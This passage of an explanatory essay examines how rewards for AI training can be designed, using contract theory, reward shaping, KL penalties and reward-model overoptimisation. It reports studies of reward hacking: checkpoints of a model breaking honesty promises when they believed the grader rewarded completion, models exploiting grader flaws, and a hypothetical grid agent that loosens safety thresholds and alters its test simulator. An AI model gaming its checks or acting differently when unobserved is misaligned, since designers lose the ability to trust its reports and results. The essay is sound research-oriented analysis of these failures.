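| Outcome y | The score of one attempt at a task | Nothing: the score still has to measure what the designer wants |
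| Share α | The factor that multiplies the score | It can exceed 1, because reward costs the designer nothing |
| Cost c | Anything that training subtracts from the reward, such as a charge for long answers | The designer often sets it, and it can be zero |
| Limited liability | No equivalent | Rewards can be negative, and the system can't turn the job down |
| Known action | A way of behaving that the system can certainly learn | The designer needs evidence that the system can learn it |
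| Unknown actions | Everything else the system might learn to do | Nothing: the designer still can't list them |

Limited liability kept the client from selling the consultant the whole project for 80, but an engineer can do the equivalent with any system. Subtracting 80 from the reward for every attempt doesn't change the order of the system's options, so the engineer can skip the fee and set the reward equal to the whole outcome. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such a sale to giving an AI the designer's true utility function. They suggest that a social network might reward its photo-tagging system for correct tags and also for advertising revenue and the size of the network, since offensive tags would probably reduce both revenue and size.

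A company that hires an AI agent from a provider is in a different position because it pays actual money. Dütting and colleagues give the example of a brand that pays a marketing agent by results instead of by the amount of text it generates. The earlier advice on choosing a share applies to such a contract, but not to the reward function that the provider used in training.

### The guarantee when reward is free

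Put an AI system in the consultant's place, with a known action that produces 90 on average and costs 10 in units of reward. Under the reward αy, this action brings the system 90α − 10. If the system ends up doing something else, that must bring it at least as much. Costs can't be negative, so αE[y] ≥ 90α − 10, which gives

E[y] ≥ 90 − 10/α

The client could keep only a fraction 1 − α of this outcome. The engineer keeps all of it.

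| Factor α | Guarantee if the designer pays the reward | Guarantee if the reward is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 40 | 60 |
| 1/2 | 35 | 70 |
| 1 | 0 | 80 |
| 10 | A loss | 89 |

The client kept (1 − α)/α for every unit paid to the consultant, which falls to zero as the share α approaches 1. In training, the designer gets 1/α for every unit of reward, and a larger factor α always improves the guarantee. Drawing the factor at random doesn't help, because the client gained from a random share only by sometimes paying less.

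A factor of 1 is still the right choice if the designer bears the cost. Suppose the 10 is the price of computing time. The designer then wants y − c, which a system with a factor of 1 maximises, so the designer is sure of 80. With a factor of 3, the system could just as well take an action that produces 100 and costs 40, since 300 − 40 equals 270 − 10, and the designer would be left with 60.

If actions have no cost, every positive factor leads to the same behaviour and the guarantee is 90. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, note that multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which behaviour is best. A designer who scales the reward therefore has to identify what else the system weighs against it.

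### A penalty for departing from the reference model

For language models, the cost is often a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. Engineers add the penalty to preserve the model's fluency and general competence. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically. If the new model always does something the reference model does once in 100 attempts, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6.

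Training then maximises expected reward minus a penalty of β times the divergence. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the known solution to this problem, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to sum to one.

The penalty takes the place of c in the guarantee. If the known behaviour has an expected outcome of E₀[y] and a divergence of D₀, then

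E[y] ≥ E₀[y] − (β/α)D₀

Only the ratio β/α matters, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Suppose the reference model produces a complete solution worth 90 once in 100 attempts, and the known behaviour produces one every time.

| β/α | Guarantee | Result if all other responses are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 90 |
| 10 | 44 | 89 |
| 20 | 0 | 43 |

The guarantee is well below the last column because it allows for responses the designer doesn't know about. For example, if the other 99 responses in 100 are worth 45 instead of 0, a ratio of 10 gives an average of only 66. This better reference model makes the trained model worse, because the penalty now outweighs much of the gain from switching to complete solutions.

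A similar example from Wang and colleagues shows why a designer might want a factor above 1. A model answers a political question with a left-leaning response nine times in ten and a neutral one otherwise. The user values a left-leaning response at 1 and a neutral one at 2. With β equal to 1 and the user's values as the reward, training raises the share of neutral answers only to 23 per cent, for an average value of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the share to 69 per cent and the average value to 1.69. These rewards are three times the user's values minus 3, so the scheme is still linear, with three times the slope.

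A very steep reward makes the penalty ineffective, so the model can move far from the reference model to exploit any error in the score. There is still a reason to keep the reward moderate in training, but it is that the score may be wrong, not that the reward is expensive.

### When the reward has a ceiling

Wang and colleagues limit how far the model departs from the reference model by keeping every reward between 0 and a ceiling B. They treat reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. The leader picks the reward to maximise the user's expected utility, and the model, as follower, responds according to the formula above.

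The best reward in this game gives B to responses that the user values above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The best threshold equals the average value of the trained model's responses under that reward. Suppose the reference model produces outcomes of 0, 60 and 90 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and B is three times β. The best scheme rewards only the outcome of 90 and yields an average of 70. A reward that rises linearly from 0 for the outcome of 0 to B for the outcome of 90 yields an average of 66.

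This doesn't contradict Carroll, because the leader knows the user's utility and can sample the reference model to learn what it does. The threshold makes the most of a limited range of rewards. Without the ceiling, a steep enough line would bring the average close to 90. (In their experiments, Wang and colleagues replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve, because small errors near a hard threshold can flip the reward.)

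The ceiling also gives some protection against behaviour that the samples miss. Since no reward is negative, training can multiply the probability of any response by at most exp(B/β), which is about 20 in this example. Behaviour that the reference model shows once in 1,000 attempts can rise to at most about 2 per cent of attempts.

A ceiling on the reward can justify a nonlinear scheme even for a designer who reasons from the worst case. Suppose the known action costs 10 and usually produces 90, but once in 100 attempts it produces 1,000. If the ceiling is 100 and a straight line has to cover outputs up to 1,000, its slope is only 0.1. The guarantee is then 99.1 − 10/0.1, which is below zero. A scheme that rises to the ceiling at 90 and stays flat afterwards gives no extra reward for the rare high output, but its steeper slope below 90 strengthens the incentive there and raises the guarantee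 to 81.

### Why a straight line still matters

Without a ceiling, the linear shape of the reward carries over better than any other part of Carroll's theorem. Under a linear reward, an action that costs no more than another and earns more reward on average must also produce more on average. No other shape has this property. Any nonlinear reward has three outcomes where the middle one earns more or less than a straight line between the other two would give it.

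- If it earns more, as under a cap, the system may prefer the middle outcome for certain to a gamble with a higher average.
- If it earns less, as under a high threshold, the system may prefer a gamble with a lower average to the middle outcome.

A known action that sometimes produces each of the three outcomes is always vulnerable, because shifting a little probability between the middle outcome and the other two can raise the expected reward while lowering the expected outcome. The table leaves out costs and uses the earlier variant of the interviews that produces 90 with probability 0.9, and 60 and 0 with probability 0.05 each.

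| Reward | A worst action that earns as much as the interviews | Its expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| y | Any action that averages 84 | 84 |
| y² | 90 with probability 0.92, otherwise 0 | 83 |
| 1 for an outcome of 90 | 90 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 81 |
| y up to a cap of 60 | 60 with probability 0.95, otherwise 0 | 57 |

A gentle curve harms the designer very little here, and even the threshold at 90 is nearly harmless because the known action usually reaches it. The cap is much more harmful because it leaves the agent no reason to go from 60 to 90.

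### Rewards that add up over many steps

A robot or a coding agent takes many steps in each attempt, and training adds up the rewards for all of them. A constant added to the reward is harmless when the system gets it once per attempt, but it can encourage the system to prolong the attempt when it is added at every step. The designer has to check such a reward for timing problems, as with the salesperson's bonus.

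*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a simulated bicycle that had to learn to ride to a goal. Its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. To see why, suppose every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns an extra 3. One move forward and one move back then earn a total of 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat them indefinitely.

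Ng and colleagues found a way to add guidance without this problem. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for a step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road to the goal, the agent earns 3 for each step the bicycle moves forward and loses 3 for each step back, so riding in a circle earns nothing extra. Over a whole attempt, the added rewards cancel out except for the difference between the last potential and the first. If every attempt ends at the same potential, the agent can't influence that difference.

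The proof for the general case is that the additions lower the long-run value of every action in a situation by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that nearly optimal behaviour also stays nearly optimal. A good potential estimates how much reward is still to come, which can make learning much faster.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of addition leads to worse behaviour in some environments. As in Carroll's theorem, a designer who doesn't know the environment can rely only on a reward of one particular form. A linear reward for progress fits this form, since adding α for each unit gained and subtracting α for each unit lost gives a total of α times the final result. But shaping only preserves the original task, so if the original reward was for the wrong thing, the system will learn to do the wrong thing faster.

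Some recent systems use this method strictly and others depart from it on purpose. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language-model agents, requires the potential to be zero at the end of every attempt, and in its experiments gives only a final reward for quality. *Tev* (2026) lets agents keep credit for partial progress, so they can learn from tasks they almost never complete. Every successful attempt still scores more than every failed one, but that doesn't determine how the agent will choose between gambles. A safe route that always stops at 90 per cent progress scores 0.9, while a route that succeeds half the time and otherwise achieves nothing scores 0.5 on average. The agent would therefore prefer the safe route, although a designer who cares only about completed tasks would want the other.

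Bonuses for intermediate steps need similar care. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus for every step can favour long attempts or a delayed finish. A one-off bonus for a milestone avoids this accumulation but can still change which route is best. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), reports a related problem with models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. Researchers identified adding up these scores as a main cause of reward hacking. When the scores are summed, the model being trained can make up for a bad step by adding several that look good. The researchers found that valuing a chain by its lowest future score greatly reduced the hacking.

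### Does training produce an agent that maximises reward?

The guarantee assumes that the trained system earns at least as much, after costs, as the known action would. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning don't in general pursue reward. Instead, reward strengthens whatever processes inside the system led to it. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish may teach it to recognise and look for rubbish without teaching it to pursue the reward itself.

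This is a good objection to assuming that a system wants reward, but the guarantee depends only on what the system does. Wang and Huang defend their own model this way, requiring only that the agent behave as if it were maximising something. They suggest testing this by checking whether its choices under different budgets are consistent enough. The agent also doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) considers agents that may take any action within δ of the best one, and assumes they take whichever of these is worst for the designer. In the running example, this lowers the guarantee to 90 − (10 + δ)/α.

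Under a linear reward, the designer can check the average outcome during training by dividing the average reward by α. The objection matters more once the system works on unfamiliar tasks and nobody is calculating a reward. Two systems with the same training score may then behave very differently, depending on what they learned to pursue.

Some systems do seem to learn to pursue reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that didn't include safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The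 researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues caution that such behaviour can vary with context, so a model may think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. If a model seeks reward, the guarantee is more accurate in training but less useful to the designer afterwards, because the model may have no reason to continue the rewarded behaviour when it believes nobody is grading.

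### What a learner does when the reward changes

Research on contracts with learning agents gives another reason to expect behaviour close to a maximiser's. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that starts out ignorant but has "no regret", meaning that in the long run it earns on average about as much as it would have by always taking the best single action. If the scheme never changes, the designer does essentially as well as with a fully informed, rational agent.

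A designer who pays can exploit such a learner by changing the scheme over time. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the designer, and the agent can succeed for certain at a cost of 1/2, succeed half the time at a cost of 1/6, or do nothing. Paying the agent the best fixed share of each success earns the designer 1/3 per round. The designer can instead offer slightly more than two thirds of each success for the first half of the rounds and nothing after that. Many simple learning methods favour the action with the highest total payoff so far, so the agent keeps working without pay, though less hard, and the designer's average rises to 5/12. This advantage shrinks if the designer doesn't know how many rounds there will be.

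When the designer doesn't have to pay for the reward, stopping it halfway saves no money and would lower the agent's average success rate to 75 per cent. Any fixed factor above two thirds makes the agent succeed every time. The example is still a warning to an engineer who corrects a faulty reward during training, because habits from the old reward can persist. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also connects contracts to the training of AI systems, but leaves open the case of an agent that keeps improving its behaviour while the designer adjusts the scheme.

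Designers may also have to learn a good scheme by trial and error, and this is easier if they consider only linear schemes. Dütting and colleagues report bounds on how much a designer loses while learning. Over a million rounds with ten possible outcomes, and leaving out constant factors, the total loss is about 10,000 with linear schemes and at least 300,000 if any scheme is allowed. Each loss is relative to the best scheme of the same kind. Linear schemes are easier to learn because a designer who slightly overshoots the best share loses only the extra pay, and in training doesn't lose even that.

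### Will the agent find the worst action?

Carroll's agent knows all its options from the start, but a system in training has to discover them. The guarantee can therefore be too low for a short training run, or too high if the system never discovers the known action, so the designer should check that the reference model already takes that action sometimes.

A model that doesn't exploit flaws in its reward early in training may still do so later. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares different flaws in a grader and finds that models began to exploit them between steps 68 and 478 of training. They found a flaw sooner if the behaviour it rewarded often accompanied good work early in training. *SimHack* (2026) finds that a model that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit and quickly adopt it. The same initial model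 can start hacking at very different times, depending on the tasks and settings.

The value of the known action matters here as it does in Carroll's model, because a system that can rarely earn reward from honest work has little to lose by abandoning it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that first hacked, then solved problems properly for a while, and then went back to hacking. When the experimenters let fewer correct solutions count towards training, the honest phase became shorter. On easier problems, one of two models kept solving them properly, but the other succeeded less often and still relapsed.

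More capable systems aren't necessarily worse in this respect. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much better coding agents do on visible tests than on hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, apparently because they were better at working out what the tests were for, but even the strongest had one.

### Does the designer want the highest average?

A reward that is linear in y treats 60 for certain as equal to a two-thirds chance of 90, so a designer who prefers the certain 60 shouldn't use one. The argument for linearity still applies to whatever the designer does value. If a program that passes nine of its ten tests is worthless, the reward should be linear in the program's value, which makes it a step function of the number of tests passed.

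The problem is harder when the designer values things that no score covers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a similar way to consult outside norms, since no designer can write them all into the reward.

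Until then, they recommend applying Holmström and Milgrom's lesson about teachers and test scores. A self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than engineers could give it, so that it still makes room for other drivers. Only the relative size of rewards matters in training, so "weaker" means small compared with the other rewards and penalties.

Wang and Huang calculate which qualities such a system would neglect. In their model, a fraction λ of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation and the rest from aims it shares with the designer. If a quality has weight w for the designer and weight r in the evaluation, the agent gives it the weight λr + (1 − λ)w. Dividing this by w gives a distortion index, which the designer can calculate before deployment by estimating λ.

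Suppose λ is one half and the designer values three qualities equally, with w = 1. The evaluation gives the first a weight of 2, the second 0.5, and the third none. The distortion indices are then 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the agent puts 73, 18 and 8 per cent of its effort into them, whereas the designer would want a third in each.

They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because tools interact in pairs. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools involve 55 qualities and 40 tools involve 820. A team that can check five qualities per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and 24 per cent with 40.

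This conclusion depends on evaluating each quality separately. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score would be worse still because it gives the agent only one piece of information, but one number can depend on every quality. A shop's profit reflects its prices, service and stock, so an owner who keeps the profit has a reason to attend to all three. Carroll's outcome y is also a single number, and it causes no distortion as long as it includes everything the designer wants.

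## Choose between linear, thresholded, capped and penalised rewards in training

An engineer who can measure exactly what they want has little reason to reward anything else, and can make the slope of that reward steep enough to outweigh the other terms in training. No such measure exists for most of what people want from a language model, so engineers often train a second model, called a reward model, to supply the score. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and its score for a new answer predicts how much people would like it. The predictions are most accurate for answers like those it learned from, but training pushes the language model towards answers unlike them.

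### How far training can push a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a language model against an imperfect reward model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, because asking people would have cost too much. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers using its "gold" scores and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

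With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If K is the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-n follows

√K × (a − b√K)

where a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.25 when K is 6.25, and is back where it started when K is 25. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance.

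*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers. Training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't avoid it either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training, with GPT-4 as the judge.

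How much divergence should an engineer allow? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that depends on the number of comparisons, M. They assume that the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. Optimisation can then raise the average true value by at most

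σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. If p is 1, the data limit is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. For the smallest of these, the best gold score followed the square root of ln M closely (R² = 0.992), though ln M itself fitted almost as well (0.990). A straight line in M fitted much worse (0.571). They selected or reweighted stored answers instead of training a language model, and their labels didn't come from people, so the formula is only a rough guide for a real training run.

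### Why the argument for a straight line can justify a cap

These results only seem to conflict with the case for linear rewards, because that case concerns the outcome the designer values. A designer who sees only a score should make the reward linear in the average true value of answers with that score, and this average may not increase linearly with the score.

The expected true value rises in a straight line with the score if the score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that the slope is then the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If the noise varies as much as the true values do, an answer that scores 4 above average has an expected true value 2 above average. A linear reward is still right, but with a flatter slope.

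Rare, large errors change the shape. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.5. But once in 1,000 answers, the error is equally likely to be anything between −20 and 20.

| Score | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.04 |

Hardly any answers are good enough to earn a 6, so almost every score of 6 is a mistake. A reward linear in the average true value would rise with the score until a little above 4, then fall. Engineers seldom know where the fall begins, and a cap is a crude way to allow for the fall.

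The next example shows how a cap can help or hurt training. Suppose the reference model gives an answer that scores 60 about 90 per cent of the time, one that scores 90 10 per cent of the time, and one that scores 300 once in 10,000 attempts. The first two scores are accurate, but the third answer may be a breakthrough or nonsense that the reward model scores too highly. As before, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. The average true value before training is 63.

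| Reward | β | Average true value if the 300 is accurate | Average true value if that answer is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 10 | 300 | 0 |
| The score | 50 | 68 | 64 |
| The score, capped at 90 | 10 | 81 | 81 |
| 90 for a score of 90 or more, otherwise 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

The cap loses 219 if the breakthrough is real, but if it isn't, the cap prevents the model from losing everything it could do before. Under the cap, the worthless answer still gets the same reward as the good one, but it stays rare because the penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as in the reference model. Without the penalty, the cap would protect the engineer much less. Strengthening the penalty instead of adding a cap also prevents that loss, but then training achieves almost nothing.

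### Saturating rewards in experiments

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways to reshape a learned score. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. The reward they recommend is

1/(1 + exp(−(s − s₀)))

where s is the answer's score and s₀ is the score of a reference model's answer to the same prompt. This curve is steepest where training starts, at s = s₀, and levels off at 1.

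The table shows results after one pass through the data. Another language model judged how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, with a correction for length.

| Reward | Win rate | Answer length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Score minus its running mean, divided by its running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0% | 3.4 |
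| Score from a reward model that averages the weights of five | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Score rescaled by its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Saturating curve | 70.8% | 1.3 |

The second-best reward in the table is linear. It subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range. Since this reward has no curve, a curved shape can't be responsible for most of the improvement. Dividing by a large range makes the reward less steep, which strengthens the penalty for leaving the reference model relative to the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation failed, perhaps because the standard deviation is much smaller than the range. Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rose with the running mean, whereas a fixed ceiling helped in a separate test.

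Fu and colleagues also report that large rewards destabilise their training algorithm's critic, a component that learns to predict future reward. This can happen even when the scores are not misleading. The saturating reward helped less with an algorithm that has no separately trained critic. The results are therefore good evidence for keeping rewards small, but weaker evidence for any particular curve.

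The benefit also varied between models. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B on another dataset, its win rate collapsed under the unshaped reward but stayed above 60 per cent under the saturating reward. Qwen3-4B improved gradually under both. The saturating reward did little to improve the best version saved during a run. Its main advantage was that performance stayed high for longer, so the engineer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. All these tests used dialogue, and Fu and colleagues leave reasoning tasks for later work.

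### When a penalty for leaving the reference model fails

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Fu and colleagues got better answers by raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which also lowered the reward model's score. This fits the early-stopping explanation, since their runs with a weaker penalty over-optimised the reward model.

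Such a penalty works only if a model can't reach large errors without incurring a large penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². For some huge t, a model can then raise that chance to 10/t.

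| Error above | Chance in the reference model | Chance after training | Increase in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | At least 10 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | At least 10 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 1 million | At least 10 | 0.00002 |

The reward stays high while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Replacing 10 with a larger number gives a larger reward, again with almost no divergence, so a model can earn any reward while being no more useful than the reference model. By contrast, if the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 requires a divergence of at least 50.

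Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. But they think real errors probably aren't independent.

They tested two reward models on random strings, and one of them also on 16,000 texts from a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of about 13. So this failure doesn't seem to threaten those reward models. It is a more serious risk when the reward is something like sales or downloads, where a few values are often enormous and recording errors can be too.

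Capping each answer's reward removes the heavy tail, but capping the average reward doesn't, because a model whose average is near the cap gains more by returning to the reference model's behaviour than by improving its answers.

Engineers can also restrict the direction of a model's weight updates. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this direction changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Confining the updates to directions from a clean run delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematics tasks.

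### Pessimism over several reward models

An engineer with several reward models can use the lowest of their scores. In the earlier example, suppose two more reward models give the ordinary answers the same scores as the first model but give the third answer 80 and 40 instead of 300. Its reward falls to 40, and training again yields an average of 81. If the answer is a real breakthrough and all three models give it 300, its reward stays at 300. The lowest score can therefore do better than a cap, but if all three models wrongly give the answer a high score, the average true value is zero again.

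*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that good ensembles reduce reward hacking, but that the hacking persists when their members share errors. Shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same comparisons. The five models averaged in Fu's table differed only in their random seeds and learning rates.

A related method subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from a single score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-n sampling. The estimate must be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, so that the reduced score doesn't exceed the true value. This protects against unusual answers that fool the reward model, but it also discourages good ones, including some of the unforeseen actions that Carroll's designer welcomes because they raise the outcome.

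### Pass-or-fail rewards and penalties for known tricks

In mathematics and programming, engineers can often replace the learned score with a check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, note that models can be optimised against such rewards for much longer than against reward models. An answer that passes can't score higher by sounding impressive. But the check may still leave something out. Fu and colleagues cite work in which rewarding only the final answer also rewarded invalid reasoning that happened to reach the correct one.

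A thresholded reward gives nothing for near misses, which makes hard tasks difficult to learn. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the engineer samples 64, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that all 64 fail and provide no training signal.

Partial credit fills this gap but creates new incentives. In one problem from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the correct answer is 117. The reward is 1 for 117 and 0.6 for 118, the result of one known slip at the end. Any other answer earns credit for its intermediate steps. Because models tend to repeat early steps to collect this credit, the designers subtract 0.3 if the reasoning goes in circles without reaching the correct answer.

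A pass mark on a learned score is riskier than one on an exact check. Kwa and colleagues find that if errors in the score are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails, the average true value of the answers that pass eventually falls back to the average of all answers as the pass mark rises. If the errors are independent but sufficiently light-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, the average keeps rising. The pass mark of 90 did well in the earlier example because 90 was an accurate score that the reference model often reached.

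Engineers also penalise tricks they have already seen. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques and earned reward for covering the points people had made. It learned to write far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points, but late in training the model began repeating the same critique. They then had the grader check for repetition first.

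Baldo and colleagues automate this work. At intervals during training, a language model reads recent answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, the penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results. Without them, the habits spread to most answers and even to the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score.

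One method in *IR³* (2026) adjusts the strength of such penalties automatically. The penalty grows while measured hacking is above a limit and shrinks once it falls below. This saves the engineer from guessing a fixed value, but all these penalties depend on a person or model detecting the hacking.

### Treat the stated reward as evidence, or optimise less

A system can also allow for mistakes in the reward it receives. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the system treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind when writing it.

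For example, suppose a designer tunes a delivery robot's reward on grass and gravel, and the robot later comes to a patch of ice. The stated reward is 100 for the route over the ice and 90 for the one over gravel, because it has no term for ice. But the designer would have written the same reward if ice were harmful, since there was none in the tests. If the robot estimates a one in four chance that crossing the ice does damage that should reduce the reward by 80, the icy route's expected reward is 80, and the robot takes the gravel. A more cautious robot would plan for the worst reward that fits the evidence. Either way, the robot has to distinguish ice from gravel and consider the possibility that the difference matters.

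Another approach keeps the reward unchanged and weakens the optimisation. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in some trusted distribution, such as the things people usually do, and picks at random from a chosen fraction, such as the top 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor proves that no other strategy with this limit on harm does better.

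In the example with the 300-point answer, a quantilizer that sampled from the top 10 per cent would almost always give the 90-point answer. The average true value of its answers would be about 90 whether or not the 300-point score was accurate.

The limit weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If each of ten decisions can become ten times as likely, a particular sequence of ten can become 10 billion times as likely. Taylor finds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They also need a suitable distribution to start from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from, which is hardest to answer for tasks that people can't do. One reason to trust human behaviour, given in *when to use quantilization*, is that designers may forget to penalise some failures but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

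*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a theoretical study of rewards that depend only on outcomes, argues that limits on optimisation may be unavoidable. In its hypothetical example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that acted at random would be too incompetent to do this.

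They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies between what a harmless, ignorant agent achieves and what a very capable agent achieves by pursuing an arbitrary goal. To stay above V, the reward must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

(1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between coin flips that land heads with probability V and ε respectively, where ε is close to what the arbitrary goal achieves.

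If V is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. The bound is alarming only with more extreme values, which Marklund and colleagues argue are realistic. They say that describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of them because most would turn out to be unattainable.

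The weakest part of the argument is the theorem's assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A relaxed version groups outcomes of equal value, but the value of one group still reveals nothing about the value of another. Reward models are useful because they generalise from some answers to others. The strength of the argument depends on how well they would generalise to outcomes far outside human experience, which nobody knows.

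Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. If the agent's initial options differ in value, some combination of reward and optimisation level improves on the ignorant agent, however few bits the designer can convey. The proof doesn't include a method for finding that level. The researchers suggest early stopping, a penalty for leaving the starting behaviour, and a reward that the designer keeps correcting while the agent works.

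### Match the reward to the measurement

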